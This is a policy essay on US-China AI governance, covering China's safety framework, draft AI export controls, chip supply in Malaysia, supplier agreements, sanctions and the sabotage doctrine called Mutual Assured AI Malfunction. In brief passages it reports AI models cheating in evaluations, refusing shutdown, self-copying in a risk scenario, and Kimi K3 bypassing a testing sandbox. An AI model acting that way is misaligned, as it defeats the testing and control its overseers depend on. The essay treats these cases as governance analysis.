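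Chinese official documents have covered the gravest AI risks for some time. The main series is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes under the CAC's guidance. The 2024 version included a scenario in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The 2025 version added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). TC260 released the third version on September 14, 2026 (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). This version discusses models that cheated in evaluations and refused to shut down, and it sorts risks into five grades. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026) notes that the framework also lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies.

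The framework is guidance, though, and the binding rules cover such risks much less. China revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, but the new clause created no legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI. A later issue says that a major state-affiliated think tank, in a report, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Plans for agent standards include some limits on autonomy but concentrate on data leaks, unauthorized tool use and cascading failures, according to the newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. China also has no counterpart to the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have let into their offices. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese standards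 instead let developers commission outside assessments.

Beijing could make more use of its authority over Chinese companies. They followed its instructions on buying Nvidia chips even when doing so hurt them. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and China undid the deal after a security review led by its economic planning agency. A foreign government that wants a Chinese developer to hold back a dangerous model therefore has to persuade Beijing. The United States and China have started to talk about this, and in October 2026 they were working on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

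### China's draft controls on AI exports

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a license to export the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Public comment closed on November 15, and the list was still a proposal in early December.

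The banned group includes tools that write malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and high-performance agents for sensitive government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the technologies that would need a license, including some designs for AI and memory chips, software for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and AI tools for finding software flaws.

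The draft would also require a license to export the weights, source code or architecture of a leading language model. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top 10 on measures such as performance, usage or training efficiency

No Chinese model released by October 20 was thought to have passed the first test. The largest training runs took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to the Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four models passed the second test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The two tests give such different results because Chinese developers, who are short of chips, favor designs that use only a small part of the model for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as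 its name indicates, uses about 95 billion at a time. At six operations per active parameter per token, it would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (6 × 9.5 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 1.75 × 10<sup>14</sup>

A developer could avoid the second test by building a slightly smaller model. The third test is harder to avoid because the draft names no ranking body, and a high rank on one narrow measure could be enough to meet it.

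The draft's exemptions are broad, as it leaves out technology that is already public and would grant automatic licenses for new open releases. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the commerce ministry's explanation, which distinguishes several ways a model can go abroad. The last column of the table adds whether Beijing could still stop foreigners from using the model later.

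| How a covered model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft | Could Beijing stop its use later? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already public | Exempt | No |
| New open release | Automatic license | No |
| Online access or an app | Exempt | Yes, by ordering the developer to end the service |
| Installed on the developer's own servers abroad | Automatic license | Probably, through the developer |
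| Installed on a customer's servers abroad | License required | Not for copies the customer holds |

The ministry said its first aim was safety, which meant preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, and its second was to encourage open-source development and cooperation. Some observers see the controls as a bargaining tool. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare earth processing. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, said in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) that the new tool would give Beijing better control over how much is exported and where. Safety and bargaining are compatible aims, and refusing a single license could serve both.

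One part of the announcement, which took effect immediately, requires companies to register exports of any listed technology in advance, naming the recipient and the end use. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration gives Beijing a record of who receives Chinese AI technology, similar to the information about chip buyers that Washington gets through Nvidia.

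Developers have also changed their models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot made similar cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest Qwen flagship without the weights. The draft can't account for all of this, since Z.ai had already carried out security reviews before an open release in August and Alibaba was leaning toward closed releases in April. But if the draft contributed, a proposal from Beijing helped change Chinese models within weeks, which no American chip rule has done.

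### Whether Beijing gains the power Washington has

The draft gives Beijing much more power over Chinese developers than over their foreign customers. Washington's power over customers comes from a product they must keep buying. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3 already has what it needs, so Beijing can only threaten to withhold the next version. If it did, the company could switch to another open model or pay for an American one.

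The draft also doesn't cover Chinese chips. It would restrict some of the technology for designing them, but the ministry said that products made with listed technologies fall outside the controls. A Huawei server could therefore leave China without a license under these rules.

China also has less legal reach beyond its borders. Its rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, contain a version of the American foreign direct product rule. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, that version provides only that the commerce ministry "may" impose requirements on foreign-made goods. The technology catalogue belongs to a separate legal regime, so even this power doesn't automatically extend to the draft AI controls.

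Beijing has more influence over customers who use Chinese models online, because it could order the developer to cut them off, though the draft exempts that kind of access for now. Beijing would also gain influence if Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, since foreign users would then depend on continued service. Closed models would be harder for other governments to test. Britain's AI Security Institute didn't need a Chinese official's permission to test Kimi K3 and find that it bypassed the institute's sandbox, but it would not be able to test a closed model that Chinese developers offered only in China.

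### Conditions for selling abroad

A developer that wants foreign customers has to follow some foreign law. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and even if the model is free. The company must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, and report serious incidents. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The Commission can fine a violator up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict the model or order it off the market.

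The largest Chinese models exceed this threshold by a factor of about two. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which no Chinese model released by October was thought to have reached. Europe can therefore ask more of a Chinese developer than California can, at least on paper.

The power to exclude a developer from a market gives a government leverage only to the extent that the developer values that market. In early 2025, DeepSeek responded very differently to regulators in Italy and South Korea. When Italy's data protection authority asked how its chatbot handled personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads in February over similar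 concerns. DeepSeek changed its privacy practices there, and the app returned in April.

Australia and Taiwan imposed narrower bans, barring DeepSeek from government devices because of the risk that data would reach China. Such bans protect the government's data but impose no requirements on the developer. None of the four countries' measures covered the weights of DeepSeek's models, so companies there could still download them and run them on their own servers, which also kept the data from reaching China.

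Some developers formally exclude a market instead of complying with its laws. Tencent's licenses for several open Hunyuan models exclude the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Europeans can still download the files, though doing so breaks the license, and Tencent can argue that it never put the models on the European market. A European company that builds one of these models into a product then takes on the legal duties itself. EU law can therefore still reach the product, but not the people who decided how to train the model.

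The rules of a foreign market do not apply to a model that a developer builds for use at home. The EU's AI Act also exempts military and national security uses, as well as research before a model goes on the market. A Chinese laboratory that trained a model for the Chinese government would have no obligations under the Act.

### Countries that could buy from either chain

A third country with money for data centers can ask for Nvidia chips, which come with American conditions, or for Huawei chips. So far few have had a real choice, because Huawei has little to sell. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but withdrew the remark the next day. That order would equal 0.2% of Huawei's expected output in 2026, and each chip Huawei exports leaves one fewer for Chinese developers.

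Beijing might accept that trade-off to win an ally or a long-term customer. Exports of 5% of Huawei's 2026 output would be tiny by American cloud companies' standards, but they would let one developer complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in about 33 days. Small exports could therefore put a developer beyond Washington's reach long before Huawei could compete with Nvidia for the world market. The buyer would still depend on Huawei for repairs, software updates and engineers, and Beijing could order Huawei to withhold them.

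Malaysia's handling of the cloud company Megaspeed shows how much influence the American supply chain still has. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on November 12, 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the Singapore company's local unit, and that he could not see which law would apply. Within a week Malaysia was investigating the unit, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. On November 24 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. Malaysia then had its investment agency tell data center operators not to host or serve any of them.

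Foreign investment helps explain this, because it gives Malaysia reasons to keep the United States, China and Singapore all content. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor, at about 60 billion ringgit, while China and Singapore each invested about 38 billion.

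Malaysia's government plans a law that would require data centers to disclose who operates them, where they are, how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use, and it expects to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027. Data centers will have to declare only chips that are under US export controls, Johari said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). As planned, the law would therefore give Washington the kind of information that suppliers' records already provide, and would probably record nothing about a cluster of Huawei chips. Malaysia could treat Huawei's Ascend chips as controlled too, since the US Commerce Department claims that its rules likely cover them, but that would mean accepting a claim that Beijing rejects.

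Electricity readings work for every make of chip, but they are a crude check. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts. If an operator secretly shipped 2,000 to China and ran the rest at full power, the site would draw 5.6 megawatts, the same as an honest site running all 10,000 chips at 80% of their rated power. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* concludes that reliable checks would require physical inventories or a way to track each processor. Many Malaysian operators rent out space for other companies' servers and can't see who uses them, so they may not know whether any chips are missing.

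### Why rival suppliers might cooperate

A country that can buy from two suppliers can escape the conditions of either one, unless the two agree on the conditions. Whether they would agree depends on how much they fear the buyer. Suppose a sale is worth *S* to a supplier that makes it alone and *S*/2 to each if they share it. Suppose also that each supplier's government expects harm *H* if the buyer gets chips from anyone. One government's results are then:

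| | Rival sells | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| It sells | *S*/2 − *H* | *S* − *H* |
| It refuses | −*H* | 0 |

When two governments can supply the same buyer, neither will refuse alone, however dangerous the buyer, because refusing while the other sells prevents nothing and loses half the business. Suppose the whole sale is worth $2 billion. If the expected harm to each government is $3 billion, both will keep an agreement to refuse as long as each trusts the other to do so. If the harm is $1.5 billion, both still prefer a joint refusal to a shared sale, but each would gain by selling in secret, so the agreement needs inspections or penalties. If the harm is $0.5 billion, neither wants an agreement.

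The Cold War produced both kinds of arrangement. In CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, the United States and its allies agreed from 1949 on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. It had no treaty and worked by consensus. The countries it targeted were not members and had strong reasons to evade it. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. The Soviet Union also copied IBM's computers, though it stayed years behind. CoCom closed in 1994. Like CoCom, American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines deny goods to a rival. They place no obligations on China's own exporters.

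The Nuclear Suppliers Group brought rival governments together to restrict nuclear exports. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year seven suppliers began meeting in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They agreed to sell listed nuclear goods only to buyers who accepted inspections and promised not to make nuclear explosives. The United States and the Soviet Union were competing almost everywhere else, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and a common rule meant that neither would lose sales to the other by being strict. Members later agreed to tell each other which sales they had refused and to consult before approving a sale that another member had refused. China joined in 2004.

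The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules aren't legally binding, and members have bent them for friendly countries. In 2008 the United States persuaded the other members to exempt India. China kept building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 allowed this. As chip suppliers, the United States and China would face the same temptation, for example with an American ally in the Gulf and a Chinese partner in Central Asia.

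### How the Khan network got round suppliers

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor that helped develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He took the designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan. Pakistani buyers then ordered parts from European companies, often one type at a time and through intermediaries, because export control lists covered complete machines better than their pumps, valves and electronics.

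Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. For Libya, it moved some of the production to Malaysia, which was outside the suppliers' group. A factory there made thousands of centrifuge parts, which the network shipped through Dubai. The factory's managers said they didn't know what the parts were for. American and British intelligence had sources inside the network, and in October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials found the parts. Libya gave up its weapons program two months later.

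Chip smugglers already use some of these methods, including front companies, false end users and routes through Malaysia. They would find it much harder to copy Khan's most damaging method, which was to have ordinary precision workshops make centrifuge parts from stolen drawings. Nobody can make an advanced AI chip that way. A supplier agreement on chips would therefore mostly have to stop diversion, because secret production would be less of a risk.

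### Where chips differ from nuclear material

Chip suppliers also keep some leverage after a sale. Unlike plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years, chips wear out and become obsolete, so a buyer who breaks the rules has to come back for new ones.

Other differences make a chip agreement harder. Hospitals, banks and universities all have legitimate uses for AI chips, while few buyers have one for enriched uranium. The number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls every year, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays at roughly 8 kilograms, by the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure. A buyer can also rent computing abroad, whereas a bomb maker has to possess the plutonium.

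The nuclear and AI cases differ most in the suppliers' interests. In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union could both see how another nuclear state would harm them. The United States and China see most AI data centers abroad as business and as a way to tie other countries to their technology. China's draft would ease exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China leads. In terms of the table above, *H* is small for most buyers and *S* is larger than the price of the chips.

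An agreement is more plausible for buyers that both governments fear, such as terrorist groups or a third state that used AI to develop biological weapons. The commerce ministry justified its draft controls partly by the danger that malicious groups would obtain hacking tools, and American officials give similar reasons for theirs. The two suppliers could start by exchanging lists of buyers they have refused, as the nuclear suppliers do, which would not require them to open their factories to each other.

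Even if its members complied fully, a supplier agreement would restrict only third countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group never limited the American or Soviet arsenals, which is part of why both governments could accept it. A similar group for chips would place no new limits on American or Chinese developers.

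## Trade pressure, sanctions and threats of sabotage

If Washington wants to change how Chinese laboratories build AI but cannot do so by withholding chips, it has to threaten or offer Beijing something else. Beijing has the same problem with American laboratories.

A threat still succeeds only if the extra loss a government expects from defiance exceeds the cost of complying, or (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*. A domestic chip industry removes only the part of *L* that comes from losing chips. Other losses, or gains, could replace that part.

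| Instrument | What the target stands to lose or gain | What makes the threat or promise credible |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restrictions | Export markets, or materials its industry needs | The sender can bear its own losses and any retaliation |
| Financial sanctions | Foreign payments, investment and assets | Banks fear losing access to the sender's currency more than losing the target as a client |
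| Technology or shared benefits | Safety methods, knowledge of the rival's projects, better models | The giver also gains from the deal and would lose something by breaking it |
| Sabotage or attack | The AI project, and perhaps much more | The sender can find and disable the project, and would risk a war to do it |

### The rare earth bargain

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons. China accounts for 91% of the world's rare earth refining and 94% of magnet production, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026).

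In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began to require licenses for exports of certain rare earths. American carmakers' suppliers ran short within weeks, which helped bring President Trump to the negotiating table, according to analysts in NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit*. The US Geological Survey put American imports of rare earth compounds and metals at only about $170 million in 2024. China's later threats were easy to believe because withholding these exports cost it little, while car plants can't finish cars without the magnets made from rare earths.

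The dispute grew that fall. On September 29 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, its 50% ownership rule for blacklisted companies. On October 9 China added five more rare earths and dozens of pieces of refining technology to its controls, with extra scrutiny for semiconductor uses. It also told foreign rare earth producers that use Chinese materials to follow its rules, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). Like the American foreign direct product rule, this requirement applied one country's law to goods made elsewhere.

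Trump and China's President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend the October 9 controls. According to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*, the United States also cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points, and China promised to buy soybeans, end its investigations of American chip companies, and issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.

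### What happened when the suspensions ran out

Neither measure came back in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced on September 24 that the wider trade truce would continue until January 10, 2027, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). On November 9, China extended its suspension to the same date in a short statement that gave no other details, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS also extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to that date, without giving a substantive reason.

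A week later the United States released its rule on rented computing. China's commerce ministry said the new curbs broke with understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. One obvious way to retaliate was to let a ban resume on sending the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Beijing's suspension of that ban was about to lapse, but on November 24 it extended the suspension into January too.

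Each government used its leverage mostly to cancel the other's. China's mineral controls led Washington to shelve the Affiliates Rule, but Washington still tightened access to chips during the truce. American pressure restored some of the mineral supply, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House was still asking in September 2026 for shipments to return to "appropriate levels". None of the published Busan terms concerned how anyone trains or releases an AI model.

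A suspended control is still useful as a threat. BIS can bring back the Affiliates Rule without further notice, and businesses on both sides have to plan for January. The truce also did not prevent smaller measures. In August 2026 China tightened exports of drone parts to the United States and penalized seven American organizations in response to US restrictions, some of which covered AI and chips, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026).

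China and the United States are trying to depend less on each other. Within a week of the Busan meeting, China told new data centers with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. In December 2025 it began requiring chipmakers that add capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers. Trump said in November 2026 that American rare earth production would catch up with China's within 10 months, a forecast that Freedom Bunker considers too optimistic. Japan's experience supports that doubt. It started looking for other suppliers after China held up shipments in 2010, yet in January 2026 China could still put pressure on Japanese companies by restricting heavy rare earths and magnets.

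A trade threat over AI would meet the same resistance. If the United States threatened new tariffs to back a demand for inspections of Chinese laboratories, it would have to be ready for American car plants to stop production. The tariffs would also do China limited harm, because Americans bought about $440 billion of Chinese goods in 2024, a little over 2% of China's GDP, and China would sell some of those goods elsewhere.

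### Financial sanctions

The US Treasury can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Most international payments in dollars pass through an American bank, so foreign banks usually drop a blacklisted client too. "Secondary" sanctions penalize foreigners who keep doing business with the target.

How much this would hurt an AI developer depends on who pays it. A company that sells subscriptions abroad could lose most of that income, while one funded by domestic customers or its government would lose little. Foreigners who download an open-weight model make no payment that could be blocked. Domestic investors can also replace foreign ones. In December 2021 the United States barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, just before it was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale but still raised about $740 million that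 month, much of it from Chinese state-backed investors.

Sanctions on China's largest banks would be a far bigger threat, but they would also disrupt payments for everything Americans buy from China. Beijing prepared for such sanctions in April 2026 by authorizing countermeasures against "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction", a term that the state news agency Xinhua said could cover secondary sanctions. The authorities can deny entry to violators, expel them and seize their assets, according to NDTV. Either country could then punish an international bank for obeying the other.

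#### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of sanctions successes is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, whose 2007 edition covers 204 episodes from the First World War to 2000. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sender wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. The minimum for a success is therefore partial compliance (3) with a substantial contribution from sanctions (3).

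| Sender's goal | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratization | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening military power | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

A demand that China slow or open up its AI development belongs in one of the lower rows, where sanctions worked between a fifth and a third of the time.

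Even those rates may be too high. An earlier edition had counted 40 successes in 115 cases. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 and accepted only five, or 4% of all the cases. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six were not sanctions cases, and that three were unclear. Hufbauer's team disputed his definitions. Counting only imposed sanctions also biases the rates downward, because it leaves out governments that gave in to a threat.

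Governments are hard to pressure into giving up security programs because they have so much to lose by complying. A government that thinks a weapon protects its survival will accept heavy economic losses to keep it. It also expects more conflict with the country making the demand, so it fears that any concession will weaken it in the next dispute. A state that held back on advanced AI would lose even more, because it would give up economic growth as well as military strength.

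Iran shows what sanctions can achieve and how a country that imposes them can undermine them. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges for enriching uranium when the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, and about 19,000 by 2015. Tougher measures from 2012 had cut its oil exports by more than half, and in the 2015 nuclear deal it agreed to keep only about 6,000 centrifuges and admit inspectors. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the inspectors had found that Iran was complying. This raised the formula's *q*, the chance of punishment despite obedience, for every later target of American sanctions.

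Sanctions seem to work better before a program starts. In a 2014 study of nuclear proliferation, Nicholas Miller found that the threat of American sanctions discouraged countries that depended on the United States from starting weapons programs, but seldom stopped programs already under way. The states that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose from sanctions. By this logic, sanctions might keep a third country from setting up its own unmonitored chip industry, but China already has one.

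### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If economic pressure fails, a state might threaten to sabotage its rival's AI projects. The main proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

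The argument is that a state that sees its rival close to building superintelligence would rather sabotage the project than wait. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and the system may threaten everyone if it doesn't. Because the rival can foresee the sabotage, it has a reason not to try to build superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly open steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. Spies first learn what to target. Insiders or hackers then secretly corrupt the training data or degrade the training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges. If that isn't enough, the state can openly attack the data center's cooling systems or power supply with cyberweapons, and then bomb the data center. They think the AI powers are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because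 large projects are fairly easy to spy on and damage.

A threat of sabotage works only if the state making it can detect the project and disable it without starting a war it fears more than the project. The chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of noticing the project in time, a 60% chance of then being willing to act, and a 70% chance that its sabotage works. It would stop the project about 34% of the time. If a domestic chip supply and a hardened site lowered those chances to 50%, 40% and 30%, it would stop the project 6% of the time. These figures are invented to illustrate how moderate reductions at each step can leave very little of the threat.

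#### Seeing the project

Outsiders can find most very large data centers even without suppliers' records, but MAIM also requires them to know how close the work inside is to superintelligence. A better training method, for instance, can bring a developer closer without any new building for outsiders to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that judging this progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. The Modern War Institute at West Point makes a similar point about the nuclear analogy, arguing that a state may not recognize the critical threshold before its rival has crossed it.

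Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage to fill this gap. Spies can work no matter who made a developer's chips, so self-sufficiency hinders espionage less than it hinders chip counting. Still, a state about to risk a war needs better evidence than one deciding whether to issue a license.

#### Disabling it

Stuxnet illustrates the limits of sabotage against a state that makes its own equipment. It destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran soon built replacements. A state with its own chip factories could do the same. If an attack destroyed 20,000 H100-equivalents in China, replacing them would take about eight days of production at Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, or two months on the much lower estimate of what Huawei could make without any foreign memory. A country that had imported its chips and could buy no more might never replace them. To do lasting harm to a self-sufficient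 state, an attacker would have to hit its chip factories as well.

An attack also has to come before training ends, because afterward the developer can keep copies of the model in many places.

Burying a data center would protect it against most strikes, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that underground construction would take three to five times as long as a normal build, giving rivals years to notice and object. Cooling such a site and replacing its chips would be hard, and it would remain exposed to insiders and hackers. Its power supply would also be vulnerable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts energy infrastructure among the targets that MAIM puts at risk.

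These are good reasons to think that a hardened project would be slow and expensive, but not that it would be impossible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once projects can resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence depends entirely on the threat of missiles, and the situation becomes dangerously unstable.

#### Keeping the response limited

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues accept that a state might risk nuclear war if it could plainly see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked one over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

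Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments keep an attack from spreading into a war by agreeing in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means and by building data centers far from cities. Hardening data centers works against both measures, because if hackers can't damage a buried site, the attacker has to choose between heavy bombs and doing nothing.

Separate supply chains also change who has the most to lose from escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists destroying chip supply chains among the more extreme forms of sabotage. Most of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, within easy range of Chinese missiles. When Chinese developers also depended on those factories, an attack on them would have hurt both American and Chinese AI projects. The less China needs the factories, the more the damage would fall on American projects alone, although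 a war over Taiwan would still be disastrous for China in other ways.

#### The critics and the reply

Wildeford and a co-author point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD depends on a clear red line. Nobody can mistake a nuclear attack, and the victim can still destroy the attacker afterward. Under MAIM, leaders must act on a judgment about research, before any harm has occurred. If they wait for certainty, they may be too late to prevent the harm.

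*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists among the scheme's key assumptions that there is a level of progress states can both monitor and interrupt. Algorithmic progress weakens this assumption each year by shrinking the projects that states need to find. The paper also finds the proposed red lines unclear and the threats hard to believe, and warns that each side's calculations could change quickly.

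Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would willingly let a rival turn its lead in AI into permanent dominance. Threats of sabotage would therefore arise whether or not anyone endorsed them, and the practical task is to stabilize them. This is a fair reply to those who call MAIM reckless, but a weaker one to those who think it won't work, because a state can badly want to stop a project and still fail to find or reach it.

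MAIM's threats of sabotage probably work best against a huge, visible project in ordinary buildings, which is how most leading developers work today. A state that expects such threats has a reason to bury its data centers and scatter its chips, and a state with its own chip industry can do both without foreign suppliers noticing. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that states can tell a threatening project from an acceptable one, but inspections require the rival's consent.

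### What a self-sufficient state might still want

Better chips, the most obvious incentive Washington can offer Beijing, have lost much of their appeal. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it could buy under license, as it tried to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More advanced chips might interest Beijing more, but they would also help it catch up.

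Offering China access to better models raises a similar problem. If an American company handed over a model's weights, it could not take them back if China broke a promise. Access through American servers is easier to withdraw, so it is more useful for enforcing a deal but less attractive to China. Chinese developers could also use that access for distillation, training their own models on the American models' outputs. President Trump ruled out sharing in September 2026, saying of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up."

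A country loses less by sharing safety knowledge. Each country would be better off if the other's AI stayed under its developers' control, so an offer to share methods for testing and containing models is credible. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. But this shared interest also makes a threat to withhold safety knowledge useless, because Washington would gain nothing by withholding a method that kept a Chinese model from escaping. Some methods would also make models more capable, which limits what either side will share.

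The best thing either government can offer the other may be assurance about its own AI projects. Chinese officials can't tell from published models how close an American laboratory is to something much stronger, and American officials have the same trouble with China. A domestic Chinese chip supply doesn't ease Beijing's worry, and it makes Washington's worse by removing suppliers' records. Each country therefore needs assurance that only the other can provide. An exchange of inspections can also enforce itself, because either side can stop admitting inspectors if the other does.

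A promise to share the future wealth from AI would be worth more but is harder to believe, because a state with a decisive lead could break its word and nobody could force it to share. Paying in stages would help, for example by building data centers on the recipient's territory early on. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI may one day help countries make binding commitments, but governments would need a credible promise before then.

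### What the talks of 2026 produced

Earlier talks had produced little. In May 2024, officials met in Geneva to discuss AI, but the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialized channel for managing risk. Later that year, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

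Trump and Xi returned to the subject at three meetings in 2026.

| Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | An agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A formal "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | An understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions, and a promise of "joint guardrails" |

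The May meeting also pointed to non-state actors as a shared threat. Bessent said that the two countries would draw up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Both countries can want this without either having leverage over the other.

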